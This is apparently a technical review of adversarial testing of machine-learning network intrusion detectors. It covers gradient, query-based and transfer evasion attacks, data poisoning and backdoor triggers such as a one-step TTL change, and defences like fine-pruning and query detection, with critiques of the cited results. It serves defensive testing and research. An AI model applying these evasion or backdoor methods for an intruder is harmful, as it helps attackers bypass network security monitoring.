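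An attack may stop working when its packets are retimed, even if their contents are unchanged. A flood depends on speed, so one that follows benign timing may be too slow to do damage. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that the method has no built-in limit on how far it moves packets from their original timing. Sharon and colleagues sent one retimed attack, in which an intruder sits between two machines, over a live connection, and KitNET missed all of it. For the floods, they report detection rates but not damage.

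*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) checked whether attacks altered to evade detectors, including LSTM and GRU networks that monitor messages between a car's components, still achieved their aim. Some altered sequences evaded detection and still worked, others lost their intended effect, and others failed to evade detection. When an attack forged one signal and replayed the rest, the gradient pushed the forged value towards one that fitted its context, which makes the message look normal but can also undo the change the attacker wanted.

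### Altered flows that hide later ones

A recurrent detector that reads several flows at a time has an additional weakness, because altered flows can affect how it classifies later, unaltered ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TEAM* on plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs that read eight flow records in a row. They altered the first six records and left the last two unchanged.

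The attacker trains a surrogate network on half of the training data. Liu and colleagues multiply the surrogate's weights on past information by a constant, both during this training and during the attack. They call this time dilation and use it to compensate for differences in how the surrogate and the real detector retain past information. In the ten-packet example, if the learned factor stayed at 0.8, a constant of 1.1 would raise the first packet's slope from 0.067 to 0.158. An autoencoder learns to alter the first six flows so that the surrogate classifies all eight as normal.

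Among DDoS flows and port scans in CIC-IDS-2017, the share of unaltered flows classified as normal changed as follows when the surrogate was the same type of network as the detector:

| Detector | DDoS, 7th flow | DDoS, 8th flow | Port scan, 7th flow | Port scan, 8th flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.04% to 35.25% | 0.04% to 7.07% | 2.28% to 2.70% | 1.81% to 2.50% |
| LSTM | 0.09% to 83.97% | 0.09% to 61.99% | 4.35% to 88.99% | 4.17% to 97.03% |
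| GRU | 0% to 95.57% | 0% to 80.20% | 4.72% to 99.73% | 4.48% to 92.72% |

The effect was much larger for the LSTM and GRU, perhaps because they keep past information for longer. For DDoS, the effect was also weaker on the eighth flow than on the seventh. This matches the simple recurrence, where changing the first six of eight inputs by ε shifts h(7) by about 1.48ε and h(8) by about 1.18ε.

Other results are less convincing. Before any attack, the three detectors already missed 92.5% to 96.1% of the DoS flows in the seventh position, although in another experiment on the same dataset they missed only 2.7% to 24.1% of DoS flows. For some attack types, the altered flows made later ones slightly easier to detect.

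Liu and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but the attacker doesn't know the real detector's weights. The attacks change flow statistics, not packets, with few limits on the size of the changes. For instance, they alter the number of packets per subflow without recalculating other features that depend on the same packets. On a busy network, an attacker would also have to get six altered flows into the right places in the detector's window, without other users' flows in between. This would be easier if the detector grouped flows by source address.

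### LSTM against GRU

*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) compared an LSTM and a GRU under the same conditions. Each had one recurrent layer of 64 units and read windows of five consecutive flow records from TON_IoT, a dataset with nine attack types and normal traffic. Each window took the label of its last flow. On unaltered data, the LSTM had an accuracy of 96.14% and the GRU 96.15%.

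The main attack, FGSM at ε = 0.1 on the full test set, reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 60.9% and the GRU's to 51.3%. Maseno and colleagues then tried FGSM and PGD with several perturbation budgets on a smaller sample. Some accuracies differ between their text and results table, so where two figures appear below, the first is from the table.

| Attack | ε | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
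| FGSM | 0.01 | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 73.7% or 80.5% | 77.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 66.1% or 75.8% | 71.2% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 60.5% | 51.7% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 63.7% or 67.8% | 74.8% or 65.8% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 32.8% | 35.2% |

At the middle budgets, the GRU is ahead by the table's figures, but the LSTM is ahead by the text's. The table and text agree on the accuracies at ε = 0.1, where the LSTM does better under FGSM and the GRU does slightly better under PGD. Maseno and colleagues conclude that neither network is better overall. The small gap under PGD could be chance, since they used one dataset and gave no range across training runs.

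Even the LSTM's clear lead under FGSM comes mostly from recognising normal traffic rather than catching attacks. It recognised 85% of normal windows, against 71% for the GRU. Because normal traffic is the majority class, this difference accounts for at least about 7 of the 9.6 points between their accuracies. According to the table of results by class, both networks recognised almost no backdoor, injection or DDoS traffic under FGSM, though the text gives different figures for several classes. As in the tests by Mohammadian and colleagues, some of the errors may also be attacks mistaken for other attacks rather than evasions.

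Two features of the design limit how far the results can be trusted. Neighbouring windows share four of their five flows, and Maseno and colleagues split the windows at random, so the test set probably contains near-copies of training windows. The attack also altered each window separately, so the same flow can appear in five windows and be altered differently in each, which a real attacker couldn't do.

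### Counting the steps

Whether a claim about a recurrent detector's memory is valid depends on how many time steps the detector processes. The LSTM in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) receives all 30 features of a flow in a single time step, so it has no earlier state to use and acts as a feedforward network with gates.

| Study | Detector | What it reads at each step | Steps |
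|---|---|---|---|
| Hartl and colleagues | LSTM | One packet | As many as the flow has packets |
| Liu and colleagues | Plain recurrent, LSTM, GRU | One flow record | 8 |
| Maseno and colleagues | LSTM, GRU | One flow record | 5 |
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* | LSTM | All 30 features of one flow | 1 |

A recurrent network that reads several flows may still base its classification almost entirely on the last one. To check this, a tester can keep the last flow in each window, replace the earlier ones with flows from other windows, and measure recall again. If recall barely changes, the detector makes little use of the earlier flows.

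## Testing without access to the model

Most of the attacks described so far use the detector's gradient, which a tester can't calculate without the weights. Outside attackers and customers testing a commercial product rarely have these. They may still be able to run a query attack, in which they send inputs to the detector and learn from its outputs. They can also train their own model as a surrogate for the detector and attack that instead. This relies on transfer, which means that an input made to fool one model often fools another.

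### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the detector returns a score, a tester can measure its slope by changing one feature at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

In this finite-difference estimate, f is the score, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a step of length one in feature i alone. The two-unit detector from the feedforward tests scores the flow a = 0.5, b = 0.7 at 0.1. With h = 0.01, changing a in each direction gives scores of 0.11 and 0.09, so the slope is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. Changing b gives 0.13 and 0.07, so the slope is 3. The tester now has the gradient (1, 3) from four queries and can run FGSM or PGD as before.

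Each gradient takes two queries per feature. With 78 features, 20 steps of PGD would take 3,120 queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES) can reduce this by changing all the features at once, in m random directions u:

g ≈ (1/2σm) · Σ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

where σ is the size of the random step. The result is rougher than a feature-by-feature estimate but may be good enough for the next step of the attack.

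The step size has to suit the precision of the detector's scores. If a detector rounds scores to one decimal place, 0.11 and 0.09 both become 0.1, and the estimated slope is zero. A tester who stopped there would report that the detector was robust when the attack had failed to measure the slope.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack by two limits, a perturbation budget and a maximum number of queries. The attack fails if it uses up its queries without changing the classification. Success rates should be reported with both limits, since a detector that withstands 100 queries may not withstand 10,000.

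### Following the boundary with verdicts alone

Many detectors reveal only whether they raised an alarm. Small changes to a flow usually leave that result unchanged, so an attacker can't use them to estimate a gradient. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the result typically changes only close to the decision boundary, so the attack has to search there.

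Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, do this in three repeated steps. The attack begins with any input that evades detection. It finds the boundary between that input and the original by repeatedly halving the distance. At the boundary, it tries B small random steps and estimates the direction of the gradient from the verdicts:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Each u_b is a random direction, δ is the step size, and φ is 1 if the altered input evades detection and −1 if it doesn't. The attack then moves in the estimated direction and searches back towards the original input for the boundary.

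Suppose the attack on the two-unit detector starts from a benign flow at (0.1, 0.7). Ten queries locate the boundary at about (0.4, 0.7), a distance of 0.1 from the malicious flow. With enough random steps, the estimated direction is close to (−1, −3). Moving 0.1 in that direction and searching back toward the malicious flow gives a new boundary point at about (0.468, 0.677), only 0.039 from the malicious flow. The shortest possible distance is 0.032, so one round removes most of the excess distance.

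The estimate works only at the boundary. Further away, every small step produces the same verdict, so the average of the random directions gives no useful information. Chen and colleagues also recommend making δ smaller as the number of features grows. A tester who submits lists of numbers can do this easily, but an attacker sending packets can only change sizes by whole bytes, and random network delays would blur the tiny differences in timing.

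An older method, Boundary Attack, takes random steps towards the original input and keeps those that still evade detection. It discards the failures, whereas HopSkipJump uses them in its estimate. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump succeeds more often than Boundary Attack, with smaller changes to the input.

### Why attacks transfer

A surrogate attack does not require the detector's outputs. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) attributes the success of such attacks to how sensitive the target is to its inputs, how closely the two models' gradients align, and how irregular the surrogate's loss is.

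A linear approximation shows how sensitivity and alignment combine. If the attacker moves the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. In the two-unit example, the score plays the part of the loss, with the sign reversed. The target's gradient is (1, 3). Suppose the surrogate's is (2, 2), which gives cos θ = 0.89. A move of 0.05 lowers the target's score by 0.14, enough for the flow to evade detection. With a surrogate gradient of (3, −1), the angle is 90 degrees and the same move does nothing. FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so the (2, 2) surrogate produces exactly the same FGSM change as the target itself would.

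The third factor favours simple surrogates. A complex model's loss can have many local peaks, and an attack may stop at one that no other model shares. Demontis and colleagues note that this can happen even between two models of the same type trained on different data. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so an attack on it is more likely to work on other models.

They also recommend pushing the input well past the surrogate's decision boundary, because an input that barely fools one model may not fool another. They tested several models, including feedforward and convolutional networks, on digits, faces and Android malware, but not on network traffic.

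### Five query attacks on three networks

Zhang and colleagues trained an MLP with three hidden layers, a CNN with ten convolutional layers, and a CNN-LSTM with five convolutional layers followed by two LSTM layers. All three took 65 flow statistics from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as input, so the LSTM layers didn't follow packets over time. One version of each network classified flows as benign or malicious with 98.7% accuracy, and another classified them as benign or as one of 14 types of attack.

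They then tried to disguise 50,000 malicious flows while keeping to their traffic rules. They used NES, HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, the pointwise attack and Opt-Attack. The pointwise attack adds noise until the flow evades detection, then restores features one at a time wherever the flow would still evade it. Opt-Attack searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. The table gives success rates in the order MLP / CNN / CNN-LSTM, and the average number of queries per successful attempt across the three networks.

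| Attack | Success, 2 classes | Queries, 2 classes | Success, 15 classes | Queries, 15 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 35.7 / 21.9 / 35.2% | 357 | 30.6 / 34.8 / 16.5% | 239 |
| Opt-Attack | 34.1 / 20.7 / 23.6% | 9,496 | 30.1 / 31.6 / 13.1% | 5,821 |
| HopSkipJump | 35.7 / 20.1 / 35.7% | 54,093 | 27.2 / 29.8 / 14.2% | 42,227 |
| Boundary Attack | 35.6 / 20.1 / 35.0% | 29,793 | 21.8 / 25.3 / 10.1% | 20,365 |
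| NES | 27.7 / 16.1 / 6.3% | 94,905 | 16.3 / 19.3 / 16.2% | 87,303 |
| Average | 33.8 / 19.8 / 27.2% | | 25.2 / 28.2 / 14.0% | |

The pointwise attack matched or nearly matched the best success rates with a tiny fraction of the queries, probably because it had only 22 features to restore. HopSkipJump used more queries than Boundary Attack, though Chen and colleagues designed it to use fewer. These methods keep shrinking the change after first evading detection, so the query counts depend partly on when each program stops.

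The CNN was the hardest network to fool in the two-class task and the easiest in the 15-class task. Most of the reversal comes from two types of traffic, slow HTTP attacks and FTP password guessing, each about a tenth of the sample. In the two-class task, the pointwise attack disguised 99.0% of the slow HTTP flows and 68.1% of the password-guessing flows from the MLP, but none of either from the CNN. In the 15-class task, the corresponding figures were 17.4% and 12.0% for the MLP, and 53.3% and 21.6% for the CNN.

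*NetSentry* reports that the dataset recorded these same two attacks incorrectly. All three networks mistook about half of the slow HTTP flows for FTP password guessing, even when the flows were undisguised. If both types are left out, the pointwise attack succeeds on about 23% of flows against the MLP and 28% against the CNN in the two-class task, and on 35% and 34% in the 15-class task. The CNN is then no longer the strongest network in one task and the weakest in the other.

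Some successes also came from flows that the networks misclassified without any attack. In the 15-class task, the networks labelled 91% to 97% of unaltered infiltration flows as benign. Infiltration flows make up a tenth of the sample but about half of the successes against the CNN-LSTM.

Many of the disguised flows may also be impossible in real traffic, even though they satisfy the traffic rules. The number of forward packets in part of a flow was one of the features that changed most, by 11.5% on average in the two-class task. Changes were capped at 20%, so any change to a count below five would be a fraction of a packet. The number of bytes in the server's initial window also changed, by 6.5%.

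### Transfer between the three networks

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the flows that fooled one network fooled the others. In each cell, the first figure is for two classes and the second is for 15.

| Flows that fooled | Also fooled MLP | Also fooled CNN | Also fooled CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | | 22% / 77% | 29% / 40% |
| CNN | 70% / 43% | | 47% / 30% |
| CNN-LSTM | 46% / 90% | 49% / 89% | |

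In both tasks, flows that fooled the most resistant network were the most likely to fool another. The 90% and 89% figures are probably inflated, because all three networks missed most infiltration flows even without an attack. Other figures may understate the risk, because Opt-Attack, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack mostly left flows just past the boundary, where Demontis and colleagues would expect poor transfer. An attacker aiming for transfer would push flows further past it.

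### Three defences against query attacks

Zhang and colleagues first combined the networks so that a flow passed only if all three classified it as benign. When they reran the attacks against the combination, the average success rate fell to 11.0% in the two-class task and 13.4% in the 15-class task, barely lower than the 14.0% for the CNN-LSTM alone.

They then retrained each network on adversarial examples made with FGSM and two iterated versions of it.

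| Average success | MLP | CNN | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, before retraining | 33.8% | 19.8% | 27.2% |
| 2 classes, after retraining | 22.9% | 13.8% | 19.9% |
| 15 classes, before retraining | 25.2% | 28.2% | 14.0% |
| 15 classes, after retraining | 15.2% | 16.5% | 11.7% |

According to the study's text, retraining reduced average attack success to 6.70% and 5.78%, but its charts show reductions of 6.70 and 5.78 percentage points. In one case, retraining instead raised NES's success against the two-class CNN-LSTM from 6.3% to 18.8%. Between 38% and 53% of the flows that had fooled the old networks still fooled the retrained versions.

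The last defence tries to detect the attack's queries. It stores up to 500 recent flows from each IP address and uses a small neural network to measure how similar they are. If a new flow is too close, on average, to its 200 nearest neighbours, the system blocks the address. Four of the attacks triggered the defence at their 201st query, the earliest possible, and Opt-Attack triggered it by its 208th.

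NES never succeeded against retraining and query detection combined, and the other attacks succeeded about 6% of the time in the two-class task and at most 8.9% in the 15-class task. Most of these successes took a single query, which means the detector had already missed the original flow. Zhang and colleagues traced them to infiltration traffic and found that restoring a timing feature they had removed raised the detection rate for that traffic above 97%. They repeated the study on CIC-IDS-2017, where every attack failed except on infiltration flows.

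The query detector is harder to judge. It produced no false alarms on streams simulated from the training data, but a real machine that repeats the same request all day might look like an attacker. An attacker could also spread queries over many addresses or mix in unrelated traffic, and Zhang and colleagues tested neither tactic. In image recognition, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports detecting query attacks much sooner, after an average of 20 queries on one dataset and 45 on another.

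### A test based on transfer alone

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) ran eight attacks against a feedforward surrogate and tested the resulting flows on fifteen models, including the surrogate. The data came from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets in one format. Apart from the surrogate, the only neural network tested was an MLP, so the results don't show how convolutional or recurrent networks compare.

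Alatawi reports recall on unaltered attacks alone and on unaltered and altered attacks combined. The test set contained 230,879 unaltered attack flows and 205,224 altered ones, so one can estimate how many altered flows each model missed.

| Model | Recall, unaltered | Recall, both together | Altered flows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward surrogate | 0.92 | 0.57 | 82% |
| MLP | 0.91 | 0.80 | 32% |
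| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 25% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Average of all fifteen | 0.87 | 0.67 | 56% |

The abstract gives the average success rate before any defence as 0.41, but a later section gives 0.56, which matches the recall figures.

PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. DeepFool's result is surprising because the attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Alatawi doesn't report how far each attack moved the features, so the attacks may not have been equally strong.

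Combining ordinary models did not help. Attack success was 0.60 under a majority vote and 0.55 when the models' probabilities were averaged. Zhang and colleagues did better with voting, but their rule raised an alarm if any one network did.

The best defence was a group of LightGBM models trained to classify flows as normal, attack or adversarial. It cut the attacks' average success rate to 0.03. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded, and the eighth, ZOO, which estimates gradients by finite differences, had a success rate of 0.27.

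That result is narrow because the same eight attacks, run against the same surrogate, produced the altered flows for both training and testing. A separate classifier could identify with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a flow, so each attack evidently leaves a recognisable pattern. The defence may have learned those patterns without becoming harder to evade by other means. Alatawi limits the claim to the attacks and transfer setting tested.

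No attack in the study adapted to the model it was meant to fool. Even HopSkipJump and ZOO, which work by querying a model, queried only the surrogate. The surrogate and the MLP are both feedforward networks, but the surrogate, which the attacks targeted directly, missed 82% of altered flows, while the MLP missed 32%. The MLP may be more robust, or it may have done better only because it wasn't the target. A tester can find out which by attacking the MLP directly.

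### What a real attacker would learn

Query attacks assume that the attacker sees the detector's verdict on every attempt, which is usually assured only if the detector blocks traffic. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, suggest that attackers could also infer verdicts from side signals such as response time. Those signals would be noisy, and the noise would most affect methods that depend on tiny changes near the decision boundary.

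Time also limits how many queries an attacker can send. Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, enough for 54,000 queries in half an hour. But one flow of the slow DoS attack lasts ninety seconds, so HopSkipJump's average of 54,093 queries would take 56 days to send one after another, and the pointwise attack's 357 would take about nine hours. Sending them in parallel would be faster but more conspicuous.

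Failed queries also alert the defender. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), about half the queries made by existing attacks that rely only on the model's verdicts are flagged. At that rate, HopSkipJump would set off about 27,000 alarms while disguising a single flow. The paper proposes attacks that penalize flagged queries more heavily than others and so make fewer flagged queries. A tester should therefore count alarms as well as queries.

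Ennaji and colleagues tried to mislead the attacker by adding noise to the features when side signals suggested probing. Under their probing attack on a random forest, the defence may have confused the attacker, but it also let more attacks through, with recall on attacks falling from 0.18 to 0.03. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, but a program that never raised an alarm would have been just as accurate, because about 89.1% of the flows were benign.

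Keeping the architecture secret does little to stop query attacks, which don't use it. It can weaken surrogate attacks, because the attacker may choose a surrogate whose gradients align poorly with the detector's. Ennaji and colleagues similarly consider transfer unreliable for network traffic, because features and their dependencies vary between networks. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, between 22% and 90% of the disguised flows transferred to a different architecture. Withholding the detector's verdicts probably protects it more than hiding its design, but it doesn't stop an attack prepared on a surrogate.

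## Testing for poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker whose traffic ends up in the training data can change the detector. Hiding its weights and verdicts does little to prevent this, because the attacker only has to send traffic and wait for the operator to train on it.

### How outside data gets into training

Companies train detectors on traffic captured from live networks, samples from their customers and published datasets. Anyone who can send packets to a monitored network can therefore add to its record of normal traffic. Traffic also changes over time, so operators retrain regularly, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the training data.

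Millions of flows are too many to label by hand, so labels usually come from rules like the one used for CIC-IDS-2017, which relied only on addresses and times. Such a rule labels malicious traffic "benign" if it comes from an address missing from the list of attacker addresses, even if the attacker never alters the labels.

An operator may also buy a trained model that already contains a backdoor. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) consider a security company that plants one before delivery. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) expect this threat to become less important as companies grow wary of outside models, so they consider an attacker who can only add traffic.

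In federated learning, many sites train one model without sharing their traffic. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the traffic, so it can't check for poisoned examples.

Operators should record where each training flow came from and which rule labelled it. If they later discover a compromised source, they can discard everything from it and retrain. However, they can't tell from the record which source is compromised.

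### One optimisation inside another

In mathematical terms, a poisoning attack is one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise A(θ*) over all P in S

where θ* minimises Σ J(θ, x, y) over D ∪ P

D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and S is the set of poison the attacker can insert. J is the training loss, as before. A measures what the attacker wants, such as the share of disguised attacks that the trained model θ* classifies as benign.

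An evasion attack can improve its input after a single gradient calculation, but an exact poisoning attack would have to train a new network to judge each choice of P. Researchers therefore usually choose a pattern by rule of thumb, insert it into the training data and train the network. If that attack fails, a better choice of P might still succeed.

A few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose ten of a million training flows carry a pattern that appears in no others, and all ten are labelled "benign". A network that treats the pattern as a sign of benign traffic lowers its loss on those ten flows without raising it on the rest. If a thousand correctly labelled malicious flows also carried the pattern, the same rule would raise the loss on them far more than it lowered the loss on the ten.

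### What to measure

To measure a backdoor, a tester trains two models on the same data with the same random seed, and adds poison to only one. Both then classify the same malicious flows, with and without the trigger. The results might look like this:

| | Missed without the trigger | Missed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2% | 40% |
| Poisoned model | 2% | 90% |

A paper could report a 90% success rate for a backdoor whose trigger already evades the clean model 40% of the time, in which case the poisoning added only 50 percentage points. The false positive rate on benign flows also belongs in the report, because a backdoor that causes many false alarms won't stay hidden for long.

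The tester should report the amount of poisoned data as both a number of flows and a percentage, and state whether the percentage is of flows, time windows or sites, since studies differ. When only a few flows are poisoned, the result may depend on which flows they are and on the random seed, so one training run isn't enough.

Label flipping changes labels and leaves the features unchanged. It has no trigger, so the tester looks for changes in recall and false positives on ordinary traffic.

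### A corrupted replay buffer

A network that trains only on new attacks tends to forget old ones. Some operators therefore keep a sample of earlier flows, called a replay buffer, and mix it into every update. If someone corrupts the buffer, the errors enter each later update.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this on a transformer, a network that relates every feature of a flow to every other. They trained it on CIC-IDS-2017 in four stages with two classes each, and benign traffic appeared only in the first stage. The buffer held 1%, 5% or 10% of the flows in each class. Their attacker could edit the stored flows but not the model.

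In the label-flipping test, the attacker gave every flow stored in the buffer a wrong label. With a 1% buffer, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. The study calls this a 1% poison rate, but 1% is the size of the buffer, and the attacker had corrupted all of it.

A model trained with no buffer scored 0.0052, so the attack did little more than cancel the buffer's protection. The poisoned model appears to have learned the newest classes, although Ariffin and colleagues conclude that it couldn't. The two classes in the last stage make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows, or 0.52%, so a model that got only those flows right would have an accuracy of 0.0052.

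They also argue that a realistic test should include benign traffic at every stage, but they ran the attacks only in the version where it appears once. The attacks would probably do less damage to a deployed detector that keeps receiving correctly labelled benign traffic. An operator would also notice such a severe collapse immediately.

In the second attack, a backdoor, the attacker altered the gaps between packets in some stored flows and labelled those flows benign. Final accuracy was 0.9992 with the 1% buffer, 0.9982 with 5% and 0.9776 with 10%. The reported success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements, but 150%, 199% and 220% in the other three.

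Success rates above 100% are possible because the study estimated them by subtracting the number of attacks a clean model missed from the number the poisoned model missed, then dividing by the number of flows that had just received the trigger. Chance differences between the models inflated one result. Triggers left in the test data from an earlier stage inflated the other two. Checking each triggered flow individually would have avoided both problems.

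The accuracy figures also seem to mix clean and triggered flows. The study's counts imply that about 4,900 triggered flows passed as benign by the end of the 10% test. Those errors would lower accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points, almost exactly the reported drop. If the figures are mixed, the backdoor harmed performance on clean flows even less than the study suggests.

Ariffin and colleagues corrupted the buffer again after every rebuild, so they didn't measure how long a single corruption lasts. They recommend protecting the buffer against tampering and regularly checking its labels and features. A checksum stored elsewhere would reveal later edits to the buffer, but not flows that were already poisoned when they entered it.

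### A trigger in one header field

Bachl and colleagues planted a backdoor in a feedforward network with five layers of 512 units and another in a random forest. Their trigger changed the time-to-live (TTL) value of a flow's first packet by one. TTL normally stays constant within a flow, so the change raised its standard deviation slightly above zero. Without the trigger, only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 had a non-zero standard deviation.

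An attacker can easily make this change to real packets. The backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the time in both models on both datasets. The feedforward network still reached an accuracy of 0.989 on clean UNSW-NB15 flows and 0.998 on CIC-IDS-2017.

To look for the backdoor, Bachl and colleagues used partial dependence plots:

PDPᵢ(w) = average of f(x) after setting feature i to w in every flow

Here f is the predicted probability of an attack. The plot for the TTL standard deviation had a deep notch at low values, although this feature should hardly matter. The plot for the mean TTL also looked odd, but because of how the datasets' makers had generated the traffic. A strange plot is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. The plots might also barely show a trigger that needs several unusual values at once, because each plot changes one feature and averages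 over the rest.

They then tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, which deletes the units that clean data activates least. This can work in convolutional image classifiers, where some units respond mainly to the trigger. It failed in the feedforward network because most units contributed to both the backdoor and normal detection, so accuracy fell before the backdoor disappeared.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on clean data, took more computation than training a new model and barely weakened the backdoor. Fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning, had a noticeable effect only when the researchers pruned just the first layer. They suspect that this worked because the trigger was simple.

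Random forests were easier to repair. Bachl and colleagues removed the tree branches that clean flows never or rarely reached. On UNSW-NB15, this eliminated the backdoor, and accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the end branches removed. On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time, probably because some normal flows also have varying TTLs and reach the same branches.

### Ten flows in a million

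In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report that altering 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in a million, is enough to plant a backdoor. They trained a feedforward network with five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and used flow statistics, such as duration or total time between packets, as triggers.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 0.97 in tests that poisoned two features together. Timing features generally needed less poison than packet rates. For password-guessing attacks, the study gives these results before and after fine-pruning:

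| Share of data altered | Flows per million | Trigger success | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

In this test, poisoning ten flows in a million produced a weak backdoor, and poisoning fifty produced a reliable one. Some pairs of features were more effective at the lowest poisoning rates. But this dataset's FTP password-guessing traffic is faulty, so the exact thresholds may not hold on other data.

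The triggers also exist only as feature values, so real packets may not be able to produce them. The TTL trigger is better evidence of what an attacker could do with real traffic.

To find the trigger, Spelter and colleagues search each feature for the smallest change that makes most attacks (for example, 80%) look benign. They try adding an amount to the feature, setting it to a fixed value, and copying its values from benign flows. This search isn't enough by itself, because clean networks are sensitive to many features too. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st.

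They therefore run the same search on a baseline model, which they train on a small set of trusted data. For each feature, they calculate how much the two models differ in the size of change needed (Δ) and in the best success rate (R). After dividing each difference by the largest one found for any feature, they combine them:

score = (Δ + R + √(Δ² + R²)) / 3

Flow duration scored 1.070 when it was the trigger, well ahead of the next feature at 0.667. When the trigger was the total time between backward packets, it scored 0.889 and came second to the backward packet rate at 0.914, so an operator who investigated only the top feature would have chosen the wrong one.

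The score can't show whether a model has a backdoor. The division always gives some feature the maximum Δ and some feature the maximum R, even if the differences are tiny. A tester should therefore run the search on several models known to be clean and see how large the differences get before the division.

Spelter and colleagues' fine-pruning results look much better than those of Bachl and colleagues. The datasets and networks differed, but another likely reason is that Spelter and colleagues removed the units that responded most to a trigger they had already identified, while Bachl and colleagues removed inactive units without using the trigger. Fine-pruning may therefore depend on finding the trigger first, and even then 26% of triggered attacks got through at one dose.

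### Poison with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds correctly labelled benign traffic to the training data, so checking labels won't expose the attack. Severi and colleagues tested such attacks on a feedforward network and on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Each training example summarised one machine's connections to one port over 30 seconds.

The attacker fits a decision tree to a small sample of traffic to find the eight most informative features. They look for a real sequence of connections that produces suitable values for those features, and repeat it from a machine whose traffic counts as benign. After the detector is retrained, the same connections act as a trigger when sent alongside malicious traffic. The attacker only adds connections, so this method is much closer to a real attack than editing a table of features.

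The main tests used botnet traffic from CTU-13, a dataset captured on a university network. Against gradient boosting, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time when 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned, and 95% of the time when 1% were. The feedforward network was generally harder to poison. The full trigger succeeded about 70% of the time and a shortened one about 40%. A third trigger, generated by a statistical model to resemble benign traffic, succeeded more than 70% of the time.

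The third result needs correcting. In a follow-up paper, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that the generated trigger often fooled the neural network even without poisoning. The attack was therefore largely evasion, which testing the trigger on a clean model would reveal.

The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of features. When an autoencoder compressed blocks of 100 connections into features for the feedforward network, poisoning 1% of the training data produced a success rate of only 6.6%, and poisoning 10% raised it to 63.4%. The trigger consisted of 50 connections, half of each block. An isolation forest trained on clean data was nearly useless for finding the poisoned data, with an F1 score of at most 0.019.

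The follow-up proposes a filter that groups the benign training examples by their values on the four most informative features, since poisoned examples share a trigger and should end up close together. The filter assumes that the largest group is clean, trains a model on that group and the malicious examples, and gradually adds the groups on which the model has the lowest loss. After including 80% of the groups, it discards the rest. An alternative, patching, keeps the remaining groups but replaces the values of their most important features with values from the accepted data.

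| Examples poisoned | Success, no defence | Success, filtering | F1, filtering | Success, patching | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0.859 | 0% | 0.906 |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 0.948 | 11.0% | 0.932 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 0.954 | 9.8% | 0.934 |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 0.871 | 9.3% | 0.926 |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 0.965 | 11.0% | 0.953 |

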